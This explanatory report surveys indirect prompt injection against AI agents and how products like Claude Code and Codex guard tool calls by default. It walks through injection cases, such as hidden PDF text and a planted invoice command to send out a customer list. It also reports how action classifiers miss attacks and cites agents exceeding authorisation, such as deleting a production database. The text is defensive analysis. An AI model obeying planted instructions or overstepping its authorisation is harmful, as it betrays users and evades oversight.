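# Default protections against prompt-injected tool execution in AI agent products and frameworks

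## How text in a document can make an agent act

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools let it run commands on a computer, search the web, read a mailbox, send messages and change files. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in a web page, email or PDF. If the agent follows those instructions, whoever planted them can use whatever access the user gave the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Nobody has found a way to make models immune to it, so much depends on the software around the model, particularly its default behavior. "Default" here means how a named version behaves on a named plan before the user or developer changes any setting.

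### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Other agents differ in detail but follow the same basic cycle. The agent software adds the user's request to a prompt that already contains standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes the whole text to the model. The model produces either a reply to the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the tool call itself, so the software does this, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model replies.

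Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace the same loop through a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent fetches the forecast from a weather service and adds it to the list of messages. The model then uses that list to compose another call, which writes the file. Here the user wanted outside text to shape the agent's next action, but an attacker uses the same route to influence what the agent does.

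Tool results also stay in the conversation. Codex sends earlier messages, tool calls and results with each new request, so planted text that an agent has read can still be in the prompt when the user later asks for something unrelated, unless the software has condensed the conversation.

### The Model Context Protocol

Some tools ship with the agent, but many others reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A firm that runs a calendar service or a database writes one MCP server, and any agent application that supports the protocol can use it. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

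An MCP server lists its tools and describes each in ordinary language. The agent application, called the host in the MCP standard, puts those descriptions into the prompt. When the model requests a tool, the host passes the request to the server and adds the result to the conversation. Both the descriptions and the results are text written by third parties, so either can contain a prompt injection.

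The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the application to decide whether a tool call should run. In its published architecture, the host application enforces consent and security policy. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Products that "support MCP" can therefore differ in whether they ask before acting, depending on how each sets up its own checks.

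### Instructions and data in one stream

The weakness is older than agents. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases.

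In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by joining its own text to a user's text, and a malicious user supplies text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the user's text as an instruction. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

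A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it. Text in a web page can make an agent act because it arrives in the same sequence as the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions for a defence to enforce. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own privileges that an outsider can get it to use.

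Developers use tags to mark which text is the user's message and which is a tool's output, and companies train their models to give the user's words more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They trained small classifiers, or probes, to identify from that activity which label a piece of text had carried. When they applied the probes to text whose style didn't match its label, text written like a user's message still registered mostly as user text, even under the tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion of this kind and 70% where they measured the most. Labels do help, but a model that relies largely on style will sometimes mistake someone else's text for its user's.

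In the first examples of prompt injection, the attacker typed instructions directly to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker leaves instructions where a model will later retrieve them on another person's behalf. The attacker can do this passively, by publishing a page for a search to find, or actively, by sending an email that an assistant will process. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text that was invisible to a person viewing a web page could still redirect the model. They also showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other services. Few applications had many services to call in early 2023, but an agent in 2026 may have access to a command line, a mailbox and the user's logged-in accounts.

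### A changed answer, an attempted call, an executed call

An injection that "works" may have changed the agent's answer, led the model to request a tool call that the surrounding software then stopped, or led it to request one that the software carried out, giving the attacker what they wanted.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 in which hidden text harmlessly changed two assistants' answers. The test document was an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, in two PDF versions. The printed pages looked the same, but the second version's text layer, which software reads and people do not see, also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Howard gave each version in a fresh session to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved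 the sixth problem correctly when given the altered version, and neither added anything when given the plain one.

Both assistants had noticed something odd. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the extra item was not on the printed page, and Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions. The hidden layer also contained requests for the solver to identify itself and to do something involving a cryptographic signature, but neither answer sheet complied with these. The assistants followed only the hidden item that looked like part of the task.

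Claude said it included the extra solution for completeness, and a person asking for a complete answer sheet might welcome it. Howard replies that the user had authorised answers to the quiz, which had five questions on the printed page, and that hidden text had enlarged the task. With one run per assistant and version, the experiment can't give a failure rate. It does show that planted text can change an agent's work without looking like an attack, and that an agent can remark on the text and still act on it.

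The quiz caused no harm, but a changed answer can be serious even when the model calls no tool. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One application contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, and the wrong person gets an interview as a result.

In an attempted tool call, the model fails but the rest of the system contains the failure. For example, the model requests an email to the attacker, and a rule blocks it or the user declines. A command that starts but fails because it has no network connection also counts as an attempt, since the attacker gets nothing. Default protections exist to prevent executed calls. David C describes the worst case of an executed call as whatever would happen if the attacker were given those tools directly. The numbers of attempted and executed calls can differ widely for the same model, so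 a published success rate means little unless the reader knows which one the testers counted.

### Where protection can sit

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to summarise a supplier's PDF invoice. The agent can read files on the bookkeeper's computer, run commands and send email. The PDF contains invisible text instructing any agent that reads it to send the firm's customer list to an outside address.

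The first protection is the model's training. Developers train models to treat tool results as information and to ignore commands inside them, which often works against plain attempts. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise, with a planted command to send out a file of secrets. On most of the OpenAI models they tried, all from 2025, the plain version succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, while a version that imitated a more trusted part of the prompt succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. They argue that models have largely memorised what known attacks look like, and that such learning fails on unfamiliar ones. So the agent may well ignore the text in the invoice and write its summary, but the bookkeeper can't be sure that it will. Adding a written warning to the agent's standing instructions does little to change this because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the warning acts only through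 the model, and later text in the same prompt can override it.

An injection scanner checks incoming content before the model receives it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that examines files, web pages and other tool results before they enter the prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the scanner adds a warning and passes the content on. In the invoice example, that warning could be enough to keep the model to its summary. But a scanner can miss unfamiliar wording, and David C notes that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. If the scanner only warns, the model can also still follow the injected instructions. Howard's sixth problem would be hard for any scanner to catch, since an algebra exercise in an algebra quiz is suspicious only because it is invisible.

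If the model requests the email, a check on the action can still stop it. One such check is an approval prompt, which asks the bookkeeper to allow or refuse the call. A bookkeeper who asked for a summary and reads that the agent is about to email out the customer list has good reason to refuse, but people who get many such prompts stop reading them closely. Another check is an action classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed call. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the invoice cannot influence it. It can block the email because sending customer data to a stranger is plainly not part of summarising an invoice.

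Because of that design, the classifier has no way to trace where a detail in a tool call came from. If the bookkeeper had asked the agent to email a summary of the invoice to the accountant, and the planted text had supplied a false address for the accountant, the resulting call would look very like the one the bookkeeper wanted. A person at an approval prompt could also miss the false address. Some calls are never checked at all. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read a file without a check because reading changes nothing, so it could open the customer list, and only the attempt to send it would reach the classifier.

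A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, regardless of anyone's intentions. The operating system or a container enforces the limits. If the agent's commands run in a sandbox with no network access, a command that tries to upload the customer list fails. If the sandbox excludes the folder with the list, the agent's commands cannot read it. But a sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to supply their own safeguards. An email tool connected through MCP could therefore send the list even if the sandbox worked as designed.

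Authorization outside the model closes that gap where someone has set it up. Ordinary software decides whether to allow a tool call, whatever the model outputs. For example, the email tool might refuse every recipient outside the firm, or refuse to send anything once the agent has opened a document from outside. David C favours such safeguards and cites a principle for choosing them from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. An agent reading the supplier's invoice should therefore have no access to the customer list, because the supplier has no right to it. Such rules hold however persuasive the planted text is. However, they also block legitimate work, such as emailing the supplier a query about the invoice, and cover only the tools and cases their author thought of.

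The checks on actions would not help if the planted text altered the summary, for example by leading the model to report a different bank account for the payment. The agent would only read the invoice and write a summary, as asked, so the approval prompt, classifier, sandbox and email tool rule would have no unrequested action to block. The bookkeeper would then pay the wrong account by hand. Only the model's training, the scanner, or a bookkeeper who compared the account number with the one on the invoice could prevent this.

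## Establishing what a product does by default

One product can have several defaults at once. In September 2026, two people could install the same version of Claude Code, give it the same request and get different protection. On a Team plan, a classifier would check the agent's commands, while on an Enterprise plan the agent would stop and ask the user. That month's version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sorted terminal and editor sessions into seven cases, only one of which started with the classifier. Anyone deciding whether a user can safely give the agent a document from outside has to know which case applies to that user.

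### Recording a default

The steps below are meant to produce a dated record of a product's default behavior that someone else could check. Each step covers something that changes the finding for at least one current product.

1. Use a fresh user profile, and write down the date, the product and its exact version. Old profiles mislead because products often keep earlier choices through an update. The version matters because, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for every plan only from v2.1.283 of Claude Code.

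2. Write down the plan, the company hosting the model, and the model. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Claude Code starts in auto mode only with newer models. With an older one it starts in Manual, the mode in which the agent asks before most file edits, commands and network requests. An organisation that has applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also gets Manual.

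3. Note the interface. A terminal, a code editor, a desktop app and a browser can each have their own rules. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, approve file edits in advance whatever the mode, so they offer no equivalent of Manual.

4. Start the product without any special options, in the kind of folder it will work in, and write down the permission mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control. If so, it recommends a mode that can edit files, and if not, a read-only one. Then close the product and start it again. In September, Claude Code could run its first session after an installation in Manual and later ones in auto mode, because it had not yet fetched its feature flags, the settings that Anthropic controls remotely. A tester who looked only once would have recorded the wrong default.

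5. Find out whether a sandbox is on, and whether the agent's commands can reach the network. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, warns that most agent products have some kind of sandbox but that users often have to turn it on. Claude Code's is optional, while Codex's is on from the start and blocks network access. Check web search separately, since it may not go through the sandbox. Codex's search tool takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces contact with live pages but can still return hostile text.

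6. Find out whether anything scans incoming content, and in which modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the scan of tool results as something that happens in auto mode. A user who switches to Manual shouldn't assume that it continues.

7. Check what project files and connectors can change. Coding agents read settings from the folder they work in, and that folder may have come from a stranger. A project's settings cannot put Claude Code into auto mode or turn off its checks, but they can start a terminal session in a mode that approves file edits automatically. They can also displace the user's own choice. By the documented order, a project file that names auto mode sends the session to the built-in default even if the user's personal settings specify Manual, and the built-in default is now auto mode. For connectors, ask what triggers an approval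 prompt. Codex always asks before a call to an MCP tool that carries a "destructive" label, so this protection depends on whoever wrote the label.

8. Run the product with nobody at the keyboard. A scheduled job can't answer an approval prompt, so the product has to refuse the call, wait, or let something else decide. From v2.1.302, Claude Code starts unattended runs in Manual and denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance. Before that version, a run that didn't fetch feature flags could start in auto mode. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works on a repository by itself, waits. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the automated workflows triggered by its changes, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, do not run until a person approves them.

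Documentation is the first source to check, but it does not always establish what a product does by default. For example, Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its own servers, and sessions then start in Manual even though the version on the user's computer has not changed. Where the documentation and the observed behaviour differ, the record should include both.

### Open, closed and in between

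Records this detailed are hard to compare across products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) offers a coarser description. It argues that agent security depends on how people set limits and approve actions, and that research has neglected this in favour of fully automatic defences. To support this argument, the paper examines 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. It classifies each product's default stance, among other things.

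Wang and colleagues use five labels for a product's default. An open default allows every action until the user restricts it. Their example is Aider, a coding agent that comes without a sandbox. A closed default denies actions until the user permits them. A partial default allows common actions but holds back dangerous ones. The code editor Cursor, for example, edits files by itself but asks before running a shell command. A tiered default differs between the layers of one product. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, denies tools at the agent level but allows those that work inside its sandbox. Wang and colleagues don't define the fifth label, "configurable", but it presumably covers tools that let the person installing them choose the default.

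The labels do not always fit the products neatly. Wang and colleagues class Codex as closed, together with two other command-line agents, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Yet Codex can edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking, at least where the folder is under version control. Its default is closed only outside that folder, which sounds more like their partial or tiered class. They also give Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode as examples of open defaults. Both modes skip approval, but elsewhere in the paper Wang and colleagues class Cursor's default behaviour as partial and Copilot CLI's as closed.

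The scheme also doesn't record whether a person or a model does the checking. In April, Claude Code asked a person before it edited files or ran most commands, and Wang and colleagues called it partial. Current versions edit files in the working folder without asking and send most other actions to a classifier. That would probably still count as partial, although a model now makes most of the decisions that a person used to make. The stance is a useful first entry in a record, but the record also needs the other entries.

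Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident they collected to open defaults, including the July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Elsewhere in the paper, they trace that deletion to a sandbox configured too broadly. If so, the case shows the danger of wide permissions, but it provides little evidence about whether users would have kept a closed default once they had work to do.

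### Defaults of current products

The table gives each product's default and the date of the evidence. GitHub Copilot has three entries because the name covers several agents with different powers. One reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Since September 2026 it has also been able to approve them, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) states that this ability is off by default.

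"None described" means that the vendor's page on protections mentions no such check. "Not checked" means that someone still has to fill in the cell from the vendor's documentation, so it is not evidence for or against the product.

| Product | What happens without a person's approval | Sandbox and network | Scan of incoming content | With no person present | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal and VS Code, v2.1.283 or later | Most reads and working-folder edits run; a classifier decides most other calls | Sandbox off until the user enables it | Yes, in auto mode | Manual from v2.1.302; calls that need approval are denied | Anthropic, late 2026; McKerchar on the sandbox |
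| OpenAI Codex, local, version-controlled folder | Reads, edits and commands inside the working folder | Sandbox on; network off; web search uses an index | None described | OpenAI's suggested command keeps the sandbox on | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex, cloud | Work inside a container that OpenAI runs | Isolated container; offline after setup | None described | Not checked | OpenAI, June 2026 |
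| Cursor | File edits; asks before shell commands | Sandbox exists; default state not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Not checked, except that workflows need approval | Not checked | Not checked | Workflows wait for a person | GitHub, March 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot code review | Comments and gives an assessment; does not approve changes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | GitHub, September 2026 |
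| GitHub Copilot CLI | Closed until the user trusts the folder | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before every action in its default, restricted mode | Sandbox exists; default state not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 |
| ChatGPT, calls to outside services through Actions | Asks before each call | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 |
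| Most Claude apps, on Pro, Max and Team plans | An automatic check decides | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Chat agents of Google and Microsoft; browser agents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

Claude Code and Codex have the fullest rows, and their defaults work quite differently. Suppose the planted text in the invoice leads each agent to try to upload the customer list with a shell command. In Codex, the sandbox blocks the network, and the agent has to ask the bookkeeper before the command can proceed. In Claude Code, the command goes to the classifier. If the classifier allows it and the bookkeeper has never turned on the sandbox, nothing else in Claude Code stops the command from reaching the network.

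The comparison would change for an email connector, because the Codex sandbox applies to shell commands. Codex would instead rely on approval, which it can request when the tool advertises side effects. Claude Code would still rely mainly on the classifier, although an organisation can require a person's approval for particular connectors. A bookkeeper who only sends files by email would therefore benefit much less from Codex's network setting than a programmer who works in a terminal.

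The evidence covers too little to rank the other products. For example, the table shows that Cursor and Gemini CLI both ask before running shell commands, but someone choosing between them would still need to find out whether their sandboxes are on.

### How Claude Code's default changed

An accurate entry can go out of date within weeks. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* described Claude Code as requiring approval by default for each file write and shell command. Anthropic released auto mode that month as a research preview. According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the feature was available first to Team customers, who had to switch it on. The digest *What's new* records that auto mode reached the Pro plan in May and the three large cloud platforms at the start of June, still as an option.

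On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), people who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults managed by an organisation did not change. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, stayed in Manual. Anthropic said it wanted to give their administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend it to them the following month.

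On 22 October, Anthropic added that automatic checking would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations. The newest Claude Code documentation describes a broader default than either announcement. From v2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan and with every provider, apart from the exceptions for HIPAA, unsupported models and administrators' settings.

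Anthropic's own pages can easily mislead readers about the default. The August announcement is still online, with an October update at the top, and further down it says that auto mode "remains opt-in for now" for Enterprise and API customers. That was true in August, but an Enterprise administrator who read it in December and then installed a current version would expect the agent to ask before each command, when it would actually use a classifier.

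Smaller changes arrive faster and attract less notice. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic's changelog listed a new check that asked the user before a web or shell tool call sent their account email address to the network. Six days later, the company narrowed the check to shell commands that also name a User-Agent (the label a program uses to identify itself to a website), and made it refuse those commands instead of asking. The same release changed how Claude Code treats "mods", add-on code that Claude can write for the user. Mods now turn on without asking in auto mode, and their tool calls no longer raise approval prompts, even if a user's rule requires one. Rules that forbid a call still apply. Anyone who tested approval prompts for mods in October would have had to test them again.

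OpenAI has also been changing Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode, released in April, in which a second agent instead of the user reviews requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's June documentation, those requests still go to the user by default. Two months later, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reported a new command-line option that turns on automatic review, and a check that blocks the use of credentials in repositories the user has not trusted.

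By the end of August, OpenAI had also retired some of the settings that its June page explains. The retired settings that Vaughan (2026) lists in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* include "untrusted", an approval policy that made Codex ask before running any command outside a known-safe set, and "--full-auto", a shortcut that ran the agent in its sandbox with no approval prompts. The shortcut had never been part of the documented interface, but people used it widely in scripts. A script that relied on it could stop working after an update, and whoever repaired the script would have to choose the agent's permissions again.

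GitHub's two changes kept the defaults but let a repository's administrators override each one with a single setting. Since March, administrators have been able to let the coding agent's workflows run without approval, and since September they have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests.

### What users do to a default

A record made on a fresh profile describes the product as the vendor ships it. The product may behave quite differently after a few weeks of use, mainly because people get tired of being asked for approval.

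When Anthropic announced the August change, it reported that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had, as of June 2026, written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. Such a rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one covering only the command that runs a project's tests, would give an attacker little. But 5% of all active users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so allowing every Python command in practice allows almost anything the user can do. These two groups make up 48% of active users, so nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost any action to run without a prompt. The share of users with a rule was also growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

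A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments and says it offers no protection against prompt injection. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The company published these figures about its own users to argue for replacing the prompts. The figures also mix units, and a quarter of sessions does not necessarily mean a quarter of people, because a few heavy users can account for many sessions. Some of those sessions may have run in containers, where bypassing the prompts did little harm. The figures do not measure how often an attacker benefited. But they come from actual use, and even with a generous allowance for bias, a large share of users lacked the protection that Claude Code's documentation described at the time.

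Product design makes it easy for permissions to drift from their defaults. Wang and colleagues found that most products let permissions grow during use, but rarely help users reduce them, and that few show users how far they have grown. Claude Code's prompts now include shortcuts for expanding permissions. When the agent asks to run a shell command in Manual mode, the user can approve it and switch the whole session to auto mode with the same answer. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders in auto mode, the user can choose to allow all such reads from then on.

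Codex users can weaken its default in a similar way. OpenAI advises them to write rules for precise commands and warns that broad rules, such as one covering anything that begins with "python" or "curl", often remove the boundary that its automatic review is meant to protect. OpenAI has not published figures on how many users have broad rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether daily use weakens Codex's default less than it weakened Claude Code's.

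The August change fixed part of the problem. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so those commands go to the classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Someone who distrusts the classifier and switches to Manual for a sensitive task may therefore get less protection than in auto mode, if a rule from last spring still allows every Python command. The record has to include a computer's saved rules as well as the mode shown on the screen, because both affect what Claude Code will do there.

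## Approval of tool calls by a person or a classifier

When no saved rule settled whether a tool call could run, the user used to decide. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that decides instead, and both justify it by citing how badly people review tool calls. The evidence about human review therefore comes largely from companies promoting a replacement for it, but some of it is hard to dismiss.

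### How well people refuse dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

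Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped very little. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. People usually call this decline approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. If a product asked less often, its users would probably still approve most dangerous commands.

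In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests. A more useful comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a piece of work. They may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read the plans. A plan describes the work in the user's own terms, while a permission prompt often shows a line of shell code.

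Expertise does not seem to prevent unsafe approvals. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI who let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. They also warn that frequent prompts can lead users to approve requests they don't understand, which they attribute to inexperience as well as fatigue.

The 13.6% may not hold in other settings, because the testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer with a real database at stake might read more carefully. The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete, because the announcement gives no figure for harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is very wide. If developers in their own projects refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers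 did, they would still let more than half run.

A more serious limitation is that the commands were openly dangerous and did not come from prompt injections. An attacker can try to choose a call that looks like part of the task, such as the email to a false accountant's address in the invoice example, and both people and classifiers might do worse on those. Anthropic cites a separate injection test by Trajectory Labs in which no attack succeeded against auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study and wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. He also worries about a malicious software package presented as a routine part of project setup, and doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

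Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity tested.

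This comparison is much weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual group may well have included riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any gain in safety.

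### What auto mode does with a tool call

Auto mode begins with the injection scanner, whose warning tells the agent to distrust suspicious content and go back to what the user asked for. The next check comes when the model requests a tool call. Anthropic sorts these calls into three tiers:

- Calls that match the user's own narrow allow rules run at once, as do calls to built-in tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text.
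- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, on the reasoning that the user can review them afterwards through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, tools from MCP servers and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic's current documentation adds exceptions. Edits to project files that can affect what runs later, such as Claude Code's own settings or shell startup scripts, go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's entire home folder, Claude Code asks the user directly in the terminal and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

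The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it reads the session and answers with one word, yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage would block a call, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves money and time because the slow reasoning runs only on calls that the first stage would block.

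The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, however the command is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised, even if it would help with the user's task. By default, it trusts the working folder and the remote repositories already connected to that folder, and treats every other destination as external. A user can clear many blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data theft, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. To send such data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

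The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, which can contain injected instructions. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When the inputs included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of actions in which the agent had overreached. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

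According to Anthropic, the classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. A project folder can contain such a file, so anyone working on a stranger's project should check that file before relying on auto mode there.

When Claude Code blocks an agent's action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit matters in an attack because a hijacked agent may keep trying.

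The limit on repeated blocks does much less when nobody is present to ask. In March, Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached the limit. Current versions still block the action but let the agent continue, so developers who choose auto mode for unattended jobs can't rely on repeated blocks to stop an agent that a prompt injection has redirected.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic measured them on three sets of actions, and the results show the drawbacks of the second stage.

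| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overreached: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls. Without that reduction, people would probably turn the product off. It also increased missed thefts from 18 to 57 in 1,000.

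The 17% is only a rough guide because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval for nine out of 52 runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository. The current rule that a user must name the specific dangerous action addresses this mistake. But the August announcement gives no new result for these 52 actions, and the default classifier model has since changed to Claude Sonnet 5, so the March figures describe an older version of the check.

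In a harder test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reported that the share missed across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

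The overall figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before the improvements, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence that the classifier generalizes. Because the test began with the dangerous action already in the record, it measures how well the classifier judges such actions, not how often planted text would lead the agent to attempt them.

All these rates are also for a single attempt. If each attempt at data theft independently had a 5.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 16% of the time in three attempts and about 69% of the time in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one will often block the next for the same reason. Even so, a low miss rate gives less protection than it appears to when an agent can keep trying.

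*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, reported much worse results. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as a cleanup that did not make clear which items to cover. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation went ahead.

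This was partly because many actions never reached the classifier. Edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check, made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be ambiguous, and they do not claim that the 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%. A bookkeeper's request for a summary of one invoice is a much easier case for the classifier. The finding about file edits is harder to discount. On cleanup tasks, where 92.9% of the unauthorised actions went through, the agent often found that the expected command was unavailable and edited the underlying records instead. Auto mode is built on the assumption that a person can catch a bad edit later, which doesn't help if the edit takes effect immediately.

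### Auto-review in Codex

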